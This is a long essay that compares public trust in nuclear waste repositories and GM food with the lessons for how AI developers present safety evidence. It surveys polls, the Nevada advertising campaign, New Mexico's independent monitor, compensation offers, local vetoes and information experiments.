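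The researchers also asked 3,334 people, in Nevada and elsewhere, what first came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Of exactly 10,000 responses, 539 were "dangerous" and 37 were "safe". Slovic and colleagues traced the dread partly to nuclear weapons, and much of the distrust to the department's decades of mishandling waste at its weapons plants, where they expected the clean-up to cost more than $150 billion. In the University of Chicago's *Federal Nuclear Dumping in Nevada Stirs Statewide Resentment* (2018), a historian of the state similarly suggested that Nevada's long experience of federal weapons and waste projects helps to explain the resentment. On this account, Nevadans judged the department by what it had done elsewhere, and a better study of the mountain's geology could do little to change that judgment.

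#### The advertising campaign of 1991–92

In January 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began funding the Nevada Initiative, a campaign to change Nevadans' minds with information. Its first big wave of television advertisements came in October and presented technical safety evidence in a form that anyone could understand. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), a hostile but detailed account, describes one advertisement in which a train rammed a waste container at high speed to show that the container would survive. In others, government scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode.

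Three weeks later, industry-funded pollsters found that 72.4 per cent of Nevadans had seen the advertisements. Of those, fewer than 15 per cent said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, while 32 per cent said they had become less supportive. Almost half did not believe the advertisements. Among all respondents, 73.8 per cent would have voted against the repository, almost exactly the same share as before the campaign.

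However, the "before" figure depends on the poll. Opposition had fallen compared with the 80.2 per cent that Slovic and colleagues reported for 1991, but risen compared with their 1989 figure. Differences between polls could easily hide a small effect in either direction, but not the large swing that the industry was paying for.

A few weeks after the poll, a utility executive leaked the campaign's internal documents. The plan described the advertisements as "air cover", proposed hiring local reporters to present the industry's side to other journalists, and called a group of trained government scientists the "scientific truth response team". The council's vice-president had testified that the campaign was meant only to inform and educate. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys began parodying each new advertisement, and a restaurant promoted its salad bar with a tomato that had supposedly survived a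 collision with a train. The council gave up the campaign.

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, blamed the campaign's failure on managers who misunderstood the dispute, on the exposure of their attempt at covert manipulation, and most of all on the public's lack of trust in the industry. The exposure cannot explain the discouraging first poll, which came before it. However, the campaign's safety evidence came from a source with an obvious interest in the outcome, and a neutral source might have done better.

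#### What Las Vegas residents said would help

*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992) reported on telephone interviews from the following summer with 701 people in the Las Vegas area. Mushkatel and Pijawka worked for Nevada's nuclear waste office, which was overseeing the federal project for a state government that opposed it. Among people who had seen or heard the industry's advertisements, 3.3 per cent said that their trust in the plans had risen and almost 41 per cent said that it had fallen. People's memories of how their trust changed are less reliable than measurements taken before and after, but the imbalance is large. The imbalance was smaller in a later poll reported by WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter, in which 10 per cent said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository and almost 30 per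 cent said less supportive.

Mushkatel and Pijawka asked people what would change their view of the risk. About 46 per cent thought they would probably change it if a neutral source reported that the risk was lower than they believed, and 56 per cent if the source reported that it was higher. The asymmetry principle predicts a gap in this direction. Only 33 per cent thought that new information from the Department of Energy would change their view, and 78 per cent believed that the department understated the risks. University scientists were the most trusted source of information about the repository, averaging 6.44 out of 10, and the federal government was the least trusted, at 3.91.

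The interviewers also asked an open question about what the department could do to earn more trust. About a quarter of the 643 answers were that nothing would work. Another 19 per cent called for honesty about the risks, and 17 per cent for more openness and access to information. Fewer than 4 per cent asked for more research on the site, and only two answers mentioned larger incentives or compensation. These answers fit Wynne's view of what people want better than the pessimism of Slovic and colleagues, though people who ask for honesty about risks may still be alarmed when they hear about them. When the interviewers suggested particular reforms, 64 per cent said their trust would improve at least somewhat if the public had more access to the department's information and decisions, and 63 per cent said the same about giving the public or the state more control.

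While the interviews were under way, an earthquake of magnitude 5.6 struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. Before the earthquake, 33 per cent of people gave the repository the highest risk rating. Afterwards 38.5 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The figure was 50.9 per cent when the question mentioned the earthquake.

#### The licence application and after

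The department applied for a licence for Yucca Mountain in June 2008. A newspaper poll that month found that 58 per cent of voters wanted to fight the project and 33 per cent wanted to let it move forward, according to the Nevada Appeal's *Poll*. The federal government then abandoned the site and, according to the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects' *2019 report and recommendations* (2019), turned to a consent-based search. The licensing agency's staff nevertheless completed their safety evaluation in 2015 and found that the application met nearly all the requirements. The main exceptions concerned land and water rights. Two years later, about two thirds of Nevadans still opposed the repository. The United States has no permanent home for about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

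Nevadans' willingness to bargain changed more than their opposition did. In polls published by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, 23 per cent wanted to negotiate for benefits in 1990 and 33 per cent in January 2002. The figure reached 43 per cent that July, just after the Senate overrode the governor's veto, and later fell to 33 per cent. Some people apparently became more willing to bargain when the project looked unavoidable, which suggests resignation more than trust. In 1992, 71 per cent of the Las Vegas sample already agreed that the government would build the repository whether Nevada opposed it or not.

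### New Mexico

The Department of Energy did open a repository in the neighbouring region, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It holds waste from the nuclear weapons programme that contains plutonium and similar long-lived elements. The repository lies 655 metres down in a bed of salt. Before it could open, the department had to assess whether the site would isolate the waste for 10,000 years. The federal environmental regulator certified the site in 1998, and the plant opened in 1999.

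New Mexico had no veto, but it had its own experts in the Environmental Evaluation Group, which began work in 1978 with money that the department gave to the state. A later federal law placed the group at a New Mexico technical university. According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, a local environmental organisation, the department paid for the group but did not choose its staff, decide what it studied or approve its reports before publication. The group published 90 technical reports, gave them away free, and regularly reported in public to legislative committees.

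In *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, Neill and Chaturvedi credit the group with much better geological data and modelling, and with moving the repository to a more suitable area. Both worked for the group, so this is its own assessment, but the relocation of a repository is a large and visible result. After the regulator certified the repository in 1998, the group still published a list of issues it wanted the department to settle first. The public should therefore learn more from a favourable report by a body with this record than from one by the department. The arrangement also eases Brundage and colleagues' worry about who pays the auditor, because the department funded the group but had few ways to use that money as leverage.

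There is less evidence about how much trust the group created. The best opinion data come from *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2011), which analysed 35 statewide surveys from 1990 to 2001. It found that the formal steps towards approval mattered for public acceptance, and the opening of the plant mattered most. People who lived closest to the plant accepted it more readily than others. This is evidence against the claim that official safety findings never change opinion. But the surveys do not isolate the monitor's contribution, and some people may just have got used to the plant. Carlsbad was also a mining town whose leaders had wanted the project, and the plant does not take spent fuel from power stations.

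The group disbanded in 2004. In February 2014 the plant had its first accidental release of airborne radioactivity, and a small but measurable amount reached the surface. The following month the group's former director, Robert Neill, said in KUNM's *WIPP* (2014) that officials were not doing enough to inform New Mexicans. He thought it essential that the government communicate its results and be available for detailed questions, as well as collect the data.

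### Switzerland

Governments can also offer host communities money. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village where the Swiss authorities were considering a repository for low- and medium-level waste. When interviewers first asked whether they would accept it, 50.8 per cent said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community. The sum varied between respondents, from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year for each resident. Support fell to 24.6 per cent. When the interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind.

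Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published the results in 1997 and attributed them to crowding out, in which payment can weaken a person's own reasons for doing something. A villager who would accept the waste as a duty to the country may feel differently if paid to take it. *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) incorporates the result into a general theory in which crowding out works against the usual tendency of higher pay to attract more takers. The economist Bolle grouped it with similar findings, including a field experiment in which Israeli kindergartens fined parents for collecting their children late and the parents came even later.

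Several other explanations fit the same numbers. Villagers may have taken a generous offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Few said so when interviewers asked, but people don't always know why they change their minds. Others may have cared mainly about their reputation. If so, they might have accepted the waste to look public-spirited, and lost that benefit when everyone was paid. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) showed mathematically that payment can reduce contributions in a society where everyone wants social approval, and that withdrawing the payment does not restore the old norm.

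The drop may also partly reflect annoyance at the second question, or an attempt to bargain, because the same people answered both. A separate group that heard only the paid offer would have provided a cleaner comparison. Wolfenschiessen's voters also later accepted a repository that came with payments to the community, contrary to what villagers had told interviewers. The canton of Nidwalden then rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

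Nevadans had little goodwill for payments to crowd out. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that acceptance depended especially on the perceived risk to future generations and on trust in the Department of Energy. Annual rebates for residents did not significantly reduce opposition. Payment therefore looks like a poor substitute for trust in both places, though for different reasons. Frey also argued, more hopefully, that the chance to take part directly in political decisions through referendums tends to strengthen civic virtue.

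### Sweden, Finland and Canada

Three countries gave local people the power to refuse a nuclear waste site. In 1991, Slovic and colleagues mentioned a Canadian official's proposal to make public consent an absolute condition for choosing a site. Finnish law already gave municipalities a veto. The Finnish company Posiva proposed a repository at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which had hosted a nuclear power plant since the late 1970s. Eurajoki's council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and the Finnish parliament ratified the plan in May 2001.

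When the council voted, it had a preliminary assessment from the national regulator, and most of the safety work came afterwards. According to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), the regulator and its outside experts have since spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project. Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021, and the regulator's review took two and a half years longer than the ministry had first requested. In August 2026 the regulator concluded that the facility met the legal safety requirements, and the government granted the licence on 22 October. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva must still pass a final inspection and has given no detailed schedule for starting. The people of Eurajoki therefore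 relied on the regulator for a quarter of a century while its work was unfinished.

In the 1990s, Sweden's nuclear waste company looked for municipalities willing to host a repository. Voters in Storuman and Malå, in the north, said no in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and the company left. It later concentrated on Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both already had nuclear plants. A national fund paid for by the nuclear industry gave the municipalities money to hire their own experts, and environmental groups could also get money to examine the plans. These groups and some scientists questioned how long the copper canisters would resist corrosion, and in 2018 a court asked for more evidence on this. Östhammar's council still approved the repository in October 2020, by 38 votes to 7. The government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

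Sweden's financial offer also differed from the one in the Swiss survey. In a 2009 agreement, the waste company and its owners promised local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor. About three quarters of it was to go to the municipality that did not get the repository, which made the offer hard to mistake for a bribe.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, a non-profit funded by the waste producers, began looking for a repository site in 2010. More than 20 communities came forward, and two areas remained by 2020. The township of Ignace, in northwestern Ontario, agreed to host the repository in July 2024. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed in November, but stressed that its members had voted only to let detailed studies go ahead, not to approve the repository. Ignace has no nuclear plant. The other finalist, South Bruce, is close to one of the world's largest, yet only 51.2 per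 cent of voters there said yes. Long familiarity with nuclear plants may help, as it probably did in Eurajoki and Östhammar, but Canada's case suggests that it is neither essential nor decisive.

The Canadian process has since had trouble deciding who counts as a host. nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports that the city of Dryden, about 20 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake, has no hosting agreement although it expects significant social and economic effects. Ignace has received C$10 million under its agreement. In October 2026, Dryden's council voted to oppose plans to fast-track the repository.

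The other problem is whether consent still counts when the government wants to move quickly. In June 2026 federal ministers nominated the repository as a project of national interest. According to World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026), listing it would change the regulatory question from "whether" the project should go ahead to "how". Opponents writing in We the Nuclear Free North's *Canada* (2026) called the plan a betrayal of public trust because it would guarantee approval whatever the safety evidence showed. The government had not listed the project by late October. Meanwhile, the NWMO continued to publish favourable findings, including one based on limited sampling that NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026) describes. Such findings could build less trust if the project is listed,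 even if the science stays the same, because people have less reason to believe in a review that cannot end in refusal.

### Testing the inference

| Site | Local power to refuse | What else residents got | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state could object, but Congress overruled it | Industry advertisements | No repository |
| Near Carlsbad, New Mexico | None | An independent monitor, 1978–2004 | Opened in 1999 |
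| Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | Cantonal vote | An offer of payment | Canton refused in 1995 and 2002 |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal veto | Long experience of a nuclear plant | Licensed, not yet operating |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal veto | Long experience of a nuclear plant, money for its own experts | Under construction |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Canada | Both had to agree | Payments under hosting agreements | Under federal review |

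Extensive technical studies accompanied both the projects that residents accepted and the one at Yucca Mountain, so the existence of such studies can't explain the difference. Yucca Mountain is the clearest evidence that safety evidence is not sufficient. One can reasonably object that it was not a fair test of good evidence, because the department kept restarting its work and the regulator's favourable evaluation arrived decades after Nevadans' opinions had hardened. But this objection implies that the timing and source of evidence matter too, and the quality of the final study can't repair either.

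Safety evidence does seem necessary, at least legally. Finland's government could not have licensed the repository without a favourable opinion from the regulator. An earlier American project, in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, failed in the early 1970s after state geologists and others pointed out technical flaws, including old boreholes that could let water in. It is less clear whether residents need the evidence, since Eurajoki agreed to the repository before most of the evidence existed. Its council may have needed only the assurance that a competent regulator would eventually assess the repository's safety and could still reject it.

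The case for a local veto is weaker than it looks in the table. There are only a few successes, and those communities partly selected themselves. If every unwilling community can leave the process, as Storuman and Malå did, those that remain will be willing even if nobody was persuaded. The 1991 survey in the *Yucca Mountain Socioeconomic Project* found that Nevadans also wanted the final say, but that four fifths of them would have used it to vote no. A veto there would have saved the department decades of effort without making anyone trust it. People plausibly listen to a safety study more calmly when they can still refuse, but experiments on giving people a say can test this better than a few case histories.

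National differences also complicate the comparison. Finns and Swedes generally report high trust in their governments, and Posiva's chief executive counted the stability of Finnish society among the preconditions for the licence. In the 1992 Las Vegas survey, by contrast, 90 per cent of respondents trusted the federal government to do what is right only some of the time or almost never. A veto and money for experts may work much better where people already expect officials to keep their promises. New Mexico is a closer comparison for Nevada because both states deal with the same federal government and Department of Energy. New Mexico had an independent monitor, but it also differed from Nevada in its type of waste and its local support.

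All these histories are also better evidence of acceptance than of trust. A council may vote yes for the jobs and tax revenue, or because the waste is already in temporary storage nearby.

### AI has no host community

An AI model has no single site, and nobody has a vote on behalf of the people it might harm. A person can stop using a chatbot, but that doesn't protect them if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. A town may be able to refuse a data centre, but that decision would be more about land, water and electricity than about whether the model is safe. The nearest equivalent to a local veto would be a national regulator that could keep a model off the market, and to most citizens such a body is as remote as Congress was to Nevadans.

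A nuclear waste repository is new to the community asked to accept it, whereas AI developers already have enormous numbers of users. Self-selection is therefore less useful for gaining consent to AI, since developers cannot look for the few willing communities and leave the others alone. Widespread use also makes it harder to tell approval from resignation, which Wynne calls "as-if trust".

The lessons about sources apply more readily to AI because they do not depend on geography. A developer that advertises its own test results is somewhat like the American Nuclear Energy Council, although AI products are more popular than nuclear waste. New Mexico's monitor is a more promising model, and a government could copy its rules on staff, topics and publication without giving any town a veto. Its pace would be much harder to copy. The group had 21 years to study one repository before the first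 waste arrived, whereas SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

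## Experiments that gave people information about GM food

Experiments on GM food can isolate the effect of information better than the histories of nuclear waste can, because researchers could randomly choose who received the information.

Experts generally consider approved GM food safe. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 review by the US National Academy of Sciences that found no convincing evidence of harm to health or the environment. *Tailored communication changes consumers' attitudes and product preferences for genetically modified food* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) describes a wide scientific consensus that GM food is as safe to eat as conventional food. Much of the European public still remained opposed. In June 1999, five EU member states imposed a halt on new approvals that lasted until May 2004.

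Many of the people who wanted to change public opinion believed in the deficit model. Before one of the largest experiments, researchers held workshops in four countries with experts from organisations involved in the debate. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, reports that most experts blamed negative attitudes on a lack of information. They expected that people who knew the facts would weigh the risks against the benefits and view GM food more favourably.

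### The four-country experiments

Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer tested that expectation on about 1,650 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and published the results in 2003 as *The biotechnology communication paradox*. Interviewers approached shoppers in malls in the summer of 1999, just as the halt on approvals began. They showed each person four beers or four yoghurts, one of which was labelled as genetically modified. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew. The GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

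Some people also received a glossy brochure with arguments from supporters and opponents. Others received a one-page sheet about the GM product and its benefits, or saw an advertisement for it. A control group saw only the labelled products. Everyone then ranked the four products and answered questions about the risks and benefits of GM food.

None of the materials changed attitudes, though the informed groups' choices did shift in a direction nobody had wanted. These groups rated the technology no better or worse than the control group did, and their opinions did not become more polarized.

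| What people saw besides the labelled products | Share who ranked the GM product first |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 0.203 |
| Advertisement appealing to social values | 0.150 |
| Advertisement appealing to innovativeness | 0.133 |
| Sheet about the GM product | 0.140 |
| Balanced brochure | 0.140 |

If people had picked at random, the share would have been 0.25, so the GM product was already somewhat unpopular in the control group. Every kind of information made it even less popular.

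Scholderer and Frewer attributed the drop to attitude activation. On this account, many shoppers dislike GM food in general but do not think about it when they look at a yoghurt. A brochure or an advertisement reminds them of their dislike, whatever it says, and they choose accordingly. A label alone seems to be too weak a reminder, according to *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods* (2000), a working paper on the same experiments by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues. If the account is right, a company could lose customers by publishing reassuring information, even if it changed nobody's mind.

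Scholderer later looked for other evidence that the materials had activated people's existing attitudes and found none. If they had, answers about risk and benefit should have followed earlier opinions more closely in the informed groups than in the control group, but they followed them about equally closely in both. Scholderer suggested that the answers were already so consistent that they could hardly become more so, or that the questions at the start of the interview had activated everyone's attitudes, including the control group's. The second explanation fits badly with the original theory, because if the opening questions had already activated everyone's attitudes, the brochure should have made no difference to what people chose.

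There are two other reasons for caution about the drop in choices. First, one of the rival beers was just as cheap and also saved energy, without genetic modification, so anyone with even a mild preference against GM had no reason to choose the GM beer once something drew their attention to the difference. Second, the control group was small. It had 202 people in the later analyses of these data, and if that was the same group, the figure of 0.203 represents roughly 40 people.

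However, the interviewers excluded anyone who gave the technology the worst possible rating on all three opening questions, so a few immovable opponents cannot explain why attitudes stayed the same.

Later researchers have sometimes made these results sound worse than they were. Sleboda and Lagerkvist list the 2003 study among those in which attitudes became more negative, and McPhetres and colleagues say the research by Frewer and others polarised people. According to Scholderer's account of the four-country data, attitudes neither became more negative nor polarised.

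An experiment by Peters, which Scholderer also reviews, shows how people can think hard about information without changing their attitudes. Peters showed 400 Germans newspaper articles and television features about gene technology and asked them to think aloud. They voiced many more negative thoughts than positive ones, and more favourable reports prompted more negative thoughts. But the positive thoughts influenced their attitudes more strongly, so the two cancelled out.

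Miles, Ueland and Frewer (2005), in *Public attitudes towards genetically modified food*, tested information about oversight, whereas all the materials above described the technology or its products. Their experiment is therefore the closest of these to telling people about an audit. Some participants in Italy, Norway and England read about new methods for detecting GM ingredients and tracing them through the food chain, while others read nothing. Scholderer, who reviewed an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, puts the number of participants at 1,150. The information affected neither attitudes to GM food nor trust in regulators. Participants welcomed the idea of an effective tracing system and wanted labels on all food made with genetic modification. They may have approved of the system without being convinced by a page of text that it would work.

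### Trust as a consequence of attitudes

The four-country experiments also varied the apparent source of the information. The brochure or product sheet carried the name of the European Commission, a "European Association of Consumers" or a "European Association of Industry". The two associations were invented, and the interviewers told participants so at the end. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, analysed the answers of 1,405 participants to examine the role of trust.

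Frewer and colleagues found very little sign that a message about GM food persuades people more when they trust its sender, as it should if lay people judge the source because they cannot judge the evidence. People's opinions of the source contributed almost nothing to changes in their attitudes. Instead, their existing attitudes to GM food seemed to shape how far they trusted the source. Someone who dislikes GM food and reads a leaflet about its benefits may conclude that the sender has a motive for writing it.

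This challenges the argument that safety evidence fails because people distrust the developer. Perhaps they distrust the developer because they dislike the technology. In that case, better evidence of the company's honesty would not address the cause of their distrust.

The effects were modest, though. In Scholderer's analysis, earlier attitudes explained between 3 and 8 per cent of the differences in how people rated the source's expertise or trustworthiness, depending on the country, and the name on the leaflet explained between 2 and 5 per cent. Scholderer nevertheless warned that a consumer organisation could lose its credibility altogether by promoting the benefits of GM food. The experiment could not test this because it measured trust in the source only once, after people had read the message. Opponents of GM food may have thought just as poorly of the European Commission before reading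 it.

People had also never heard of two of the sources, so they had little to judge them by except the message, their own opinion of GM food, and the words "industry" or "consumers". These words did affect judgments in Denmark, Italy and the United Kingdom, where people considered the industry association less honest than the other sources. Germans trusted it about as much as the others. People have more information for judging an AI developer that has been in the news for years.

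Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from surveys. They used three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food to compare two explanations of why trust and acceptance go together. In the first, people who trust regulators see less risk and more benefit, and so accept GM food. In the second, people's general feeling that GM food is good or bad shapes their other judgements about it, including how much they trust regulators. The second explanation fitted the data better, and Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust expressed how acceptable people found GM food rather than determining it.

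Surveys taken at a single moment are weak evidence of whether trust shapes attitudes to GM food or merely expresses them, and other researchers have drawn the opposite practical lesson from such surveys. Durant and Legge (2005) analysed a 1999 survey of Europeans and found that support for GM food was probably linked to trust in government. They recommended campaigns about regulators' ability and willingness to protect the public, because campaigns about the science might be ineffective or even counterproductive. If trust merely expresses attitudes, the campaigns they recommended would also have disappointing results, as the page about traceability did.

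The imaginary plant managers in White and Eiser's study gained and lost trust according to what they did, so trust cannot be only a by-product of attitudes. Trust and attitudes probably influence each other, and attitudes probably affect trust more when people know little about how the organisation has behaved.

### Tasting the cheese

Eating GM food might change people's attitudes even if leaflets don't. Scholderer thought it odd that earlier researchers had largely ignored taste, and analysed an experiment from 2000 designed around it. In the experiment, 746 people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden first tasted eight cheeses. Three weeks later they tasted two more samples, including the type they had liked best.

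One group of 332 people saw a label on this favourite cheese stating that it came from a genetically modified starter culture and contained a third of the fat of regular cheese. A second group of 313 saw only the statement about genetic modification, and a control group of 86 saw a three-digit code. Everyone then answered questions about gene technology in food.

People who believed they had eaten GM cheese thought better of GM food than the control group did. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary) with the health claim and 0.31 without it. The researchers also estimated how much genetic modification put people off a product. On this measure, people who had seen the health claim were more favourable than the control group by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for people who had seen only the GM label. Scholderer had not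 expected attitudes to change at all.

The cheese had not been genetically modified, and the researchers told the participants so afterwards. Using unmodified cheese was a reasonable way to hold the taste constant, but it meant the result depended on false information. The control group was small, so its average is less certain than the others. Every group tasted cheese, so without a group that only read about the GM cheese, the experiment cannot show how much the pleasure of eating contributed. Some people may simply have found it awkward to condemn something they had just eaten and enjoyed.

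People who use a chatbot every day are more like the cheese tasters than the mall shoppers. Good experiences with it may improve their opinion of AI more than a system card does. However, the experiment measured opinions of GM food as a technology, and people can like a product without trusting the company that makes it.

### Experiments in which information worked

#### Messages about scientific consensus

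The strongest evidence that information can work comes from experiments with messages that state how many scientists agree on something. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 randomised experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. They announced their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result.

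Seeing one such message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations on average, but changed their own beliefs by only 0.12. In the eight experiments on GM food, the figures were 0.56 and 0.16. An effect of 0.16 is small but reliably above zero. It means that the average person who saw the message held a more accurate belief than about 56 per cent of those who did not. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found no sign that the messages generally backfired.

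The effect may be a little smaller than it looks. In the seven experiments whose researchers had registered their plans beforehand, the average change in belief was 0.08, and the margin of error included zero. Most of the experiments were online and measured people's answers straight after a short message. Participants may also just remember the figure they have read, or give the answer they think the researchers want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* uses two large datasets on climate messages to argue that people's misperceptions really do change. None of the GM food experiments described here includes an equivalent test.

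The content of the message can increase the effect. In an experiment described in Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, van Stekelenburg and others explained to people what scientific consensus is, then told them what most scientists think. This corrected mistaken beliefs about the safety of GM food but worked less well for climate change. Hasell, Lyons and colleagues wrote messages for Americans who were highly concerned about the environment. First-person stories that linked accepting the science on climate change to accepting the science on GM food worked better. The theory of value similarity would predict this, because the narrator starts from something the audience already cares about.

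#### Teaching the science

McPhetres and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had failed because they pressed the benefits or low risks of GM food on people who disagreed. They wanted to teach the basic science neutrally instead.

The first question was whether people who knew more viewed GM food more favourably. In a US survey of 778 people, general knowledge of science was only weakly related to willingness to eat GM food (a standardised coefficient of 0.12). In a second sample of 677 Americans, knowledge of GM technology predicted attitudes better (0.22) than general scientific knowledge did (0.14), but a preference for natural food was a much stronger predictor than either (−0.50).

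These results resemble those of a 2008 meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues, which combined studies of people's knowledge of science and their attitudes to it. According to McPhetres and colleagues' summary, people who knew more about science had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general. Attitudes to GM food were only weakly related to general scientific knowledge, and more strongly related to knowledge of biology and biotechnology. The deficit model is therefore partly right about who holds favourable attitudes. But these correlations do not show that teaching people would change their minds, since people who already like a technology may choose to read about it.

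According to the University of Rochester, McPhetres and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with 231 American undergraduates, using learning materials that a biologist had checked. Students who learned the science came to view GM food more favourably, saw it as less risky and were more willing to eat it. Ag-West Bio's *Modifying attitudes on genetic modification* reports that 68 per cent of those students were willing to eat GM food, compared with 46 per cent of the control group, and that 27 per cent saw no risks in it, compared with 16 per cent.

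These differences are large by the standards of this research. But producing them took five weeks of study by students who earned extra course credit and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Few members of the public will spend that much time learning how a language model works.

McPhetres told The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, that telling people scientists consider GM food safe doesn't work. That seems too strong, since the meta-analysis suggests that such messages work slightly. But the difference between giving people conclusions and teaching them the science matters for AI developers, because their short summaries mostly give conclusions and their full system cards assume that the reader already knows the science.

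#### Updating on the evidence

*Does providing scientific information affect climate change and GMO policy preferences* (Diamond, Bernauer and Mayer, 2020) reports a survey experiment with 3,000 people in Germany and the United States. Some participants read a scientific message about climate change or GM food. The message moved their policy preferences towards prevailing scientific opinion, and most of the movement came from people who had previously disagreed with that opinion.

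The larger shift among sceptics is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, because people learn most from evidence they did not expect. If sceptics had mainly defended their existing views, we would expect them to have shifted less than others. Another possible explanation is that people who already agreed with the scientists could not move much closer to their view.

The effect of a message generally did not depend on how much people trusted its source, although a careful Bayesian would give more weight to a reliable one. Trust in science made no difference either, except on GM food in the United States. In extracts published by the Genetic Literacy Project, Diamond, Bernauer and Mayer suggest that most people held only weak opinions on these subjects. Such people may accept a plausible message without asking much about who wrote it. That would help a developer whose audience has not made up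 its mind, but it would also help a rival with a misleading message.

#### Vermont's labels

Vermont is the only US state to have put mandatory GM labels into effect. People learned from the labels that a food contained GM ingredients, but not whether these were safe. Many in the industry feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared changes in opinion in Vermont with changes nationally, and estimated that labelling had reduced opposition by 19 per cent. The study surveyed more than 7,800 consumers from 2014 to 2017, according to Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018). Opposition fell in Vermont while it continued to rise nationally.

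The two surveys asked different questions, which seriously weakens the comparison. According to Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018), the Vermont survey asked how far people supported or opposed GM food, while the national survey asked how concerned they were about it. Someone can become more concerned without becoming more opposed, so part of the difference in results may come from the wording. Opinion in Vermont may also have changed for reasons specific to the state. The comparison is hard to repeat in another state because the United States introduced a national disclosure standard in 2018, as Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025) note in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*.

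Still, the result counts against the simplest version of attitude activation, in which any reminder of genetic modification turns people against it. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give consumers a sense of control, which would reduce the perceived risk. Lusk told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue, that people may also have seen the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be acceptable. If so, people accepted the technology because they trusted the companies, and the label did not increase that trust.

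Labels may also affect what people say more than what they choose. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students still selected products with a GM label even when they noticed it and believed that GM food was dangerous. Findings about GM labels may not apply to the labels tested on AI systems, because those are endorsements of a product and Vermont's GM label only disclosed an ingredient.

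### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Consensus messages had a fairly large effect on what people thought scientists believe, but less than a third as large an effect on people's own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues cite research on climate change that found a still smaller effect on attitudes (0.09) and suggests that support for policies and willingness to act are harder to change than beliefs.

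The four-country experiments measured attitudes and choices, which one should expect to change little. They could also easily have missed a small improvement. With 202 people in the control group and about 1,200 in the others, a simple comparison would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. The finding of no change in attitudes is therefore compatible with an effect about as large as the one the consensus messages produced, but not with the conversion that the experts at the workshops were hoping for.

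The fall in choices is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Reminding people about something they disliked might really have caused it, and the students who ignored GM labels may not have disliked GM food enough to react the same way. But the result comes from one set of experiments, with an awkward choice of beers, and Scholderer looked for activation and found no evidence of it. An AI developer would be unwise to stop publishing safety results because of this finding.

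The effect of information also seems to depend on how settled people's opinions already were. Frewer and Scholderer's team ran their experiments in Europe at the height of the dispute, and cautioned in the working paper that the results probably apply only where attitudes to GM food are already well established. Diamond, Bernauer and Mayer thought their participants' opinions were weak, and found that they shifted more. The sceptics' opinions shifted most, which suggests that negative opinions aren't necessarily settled.

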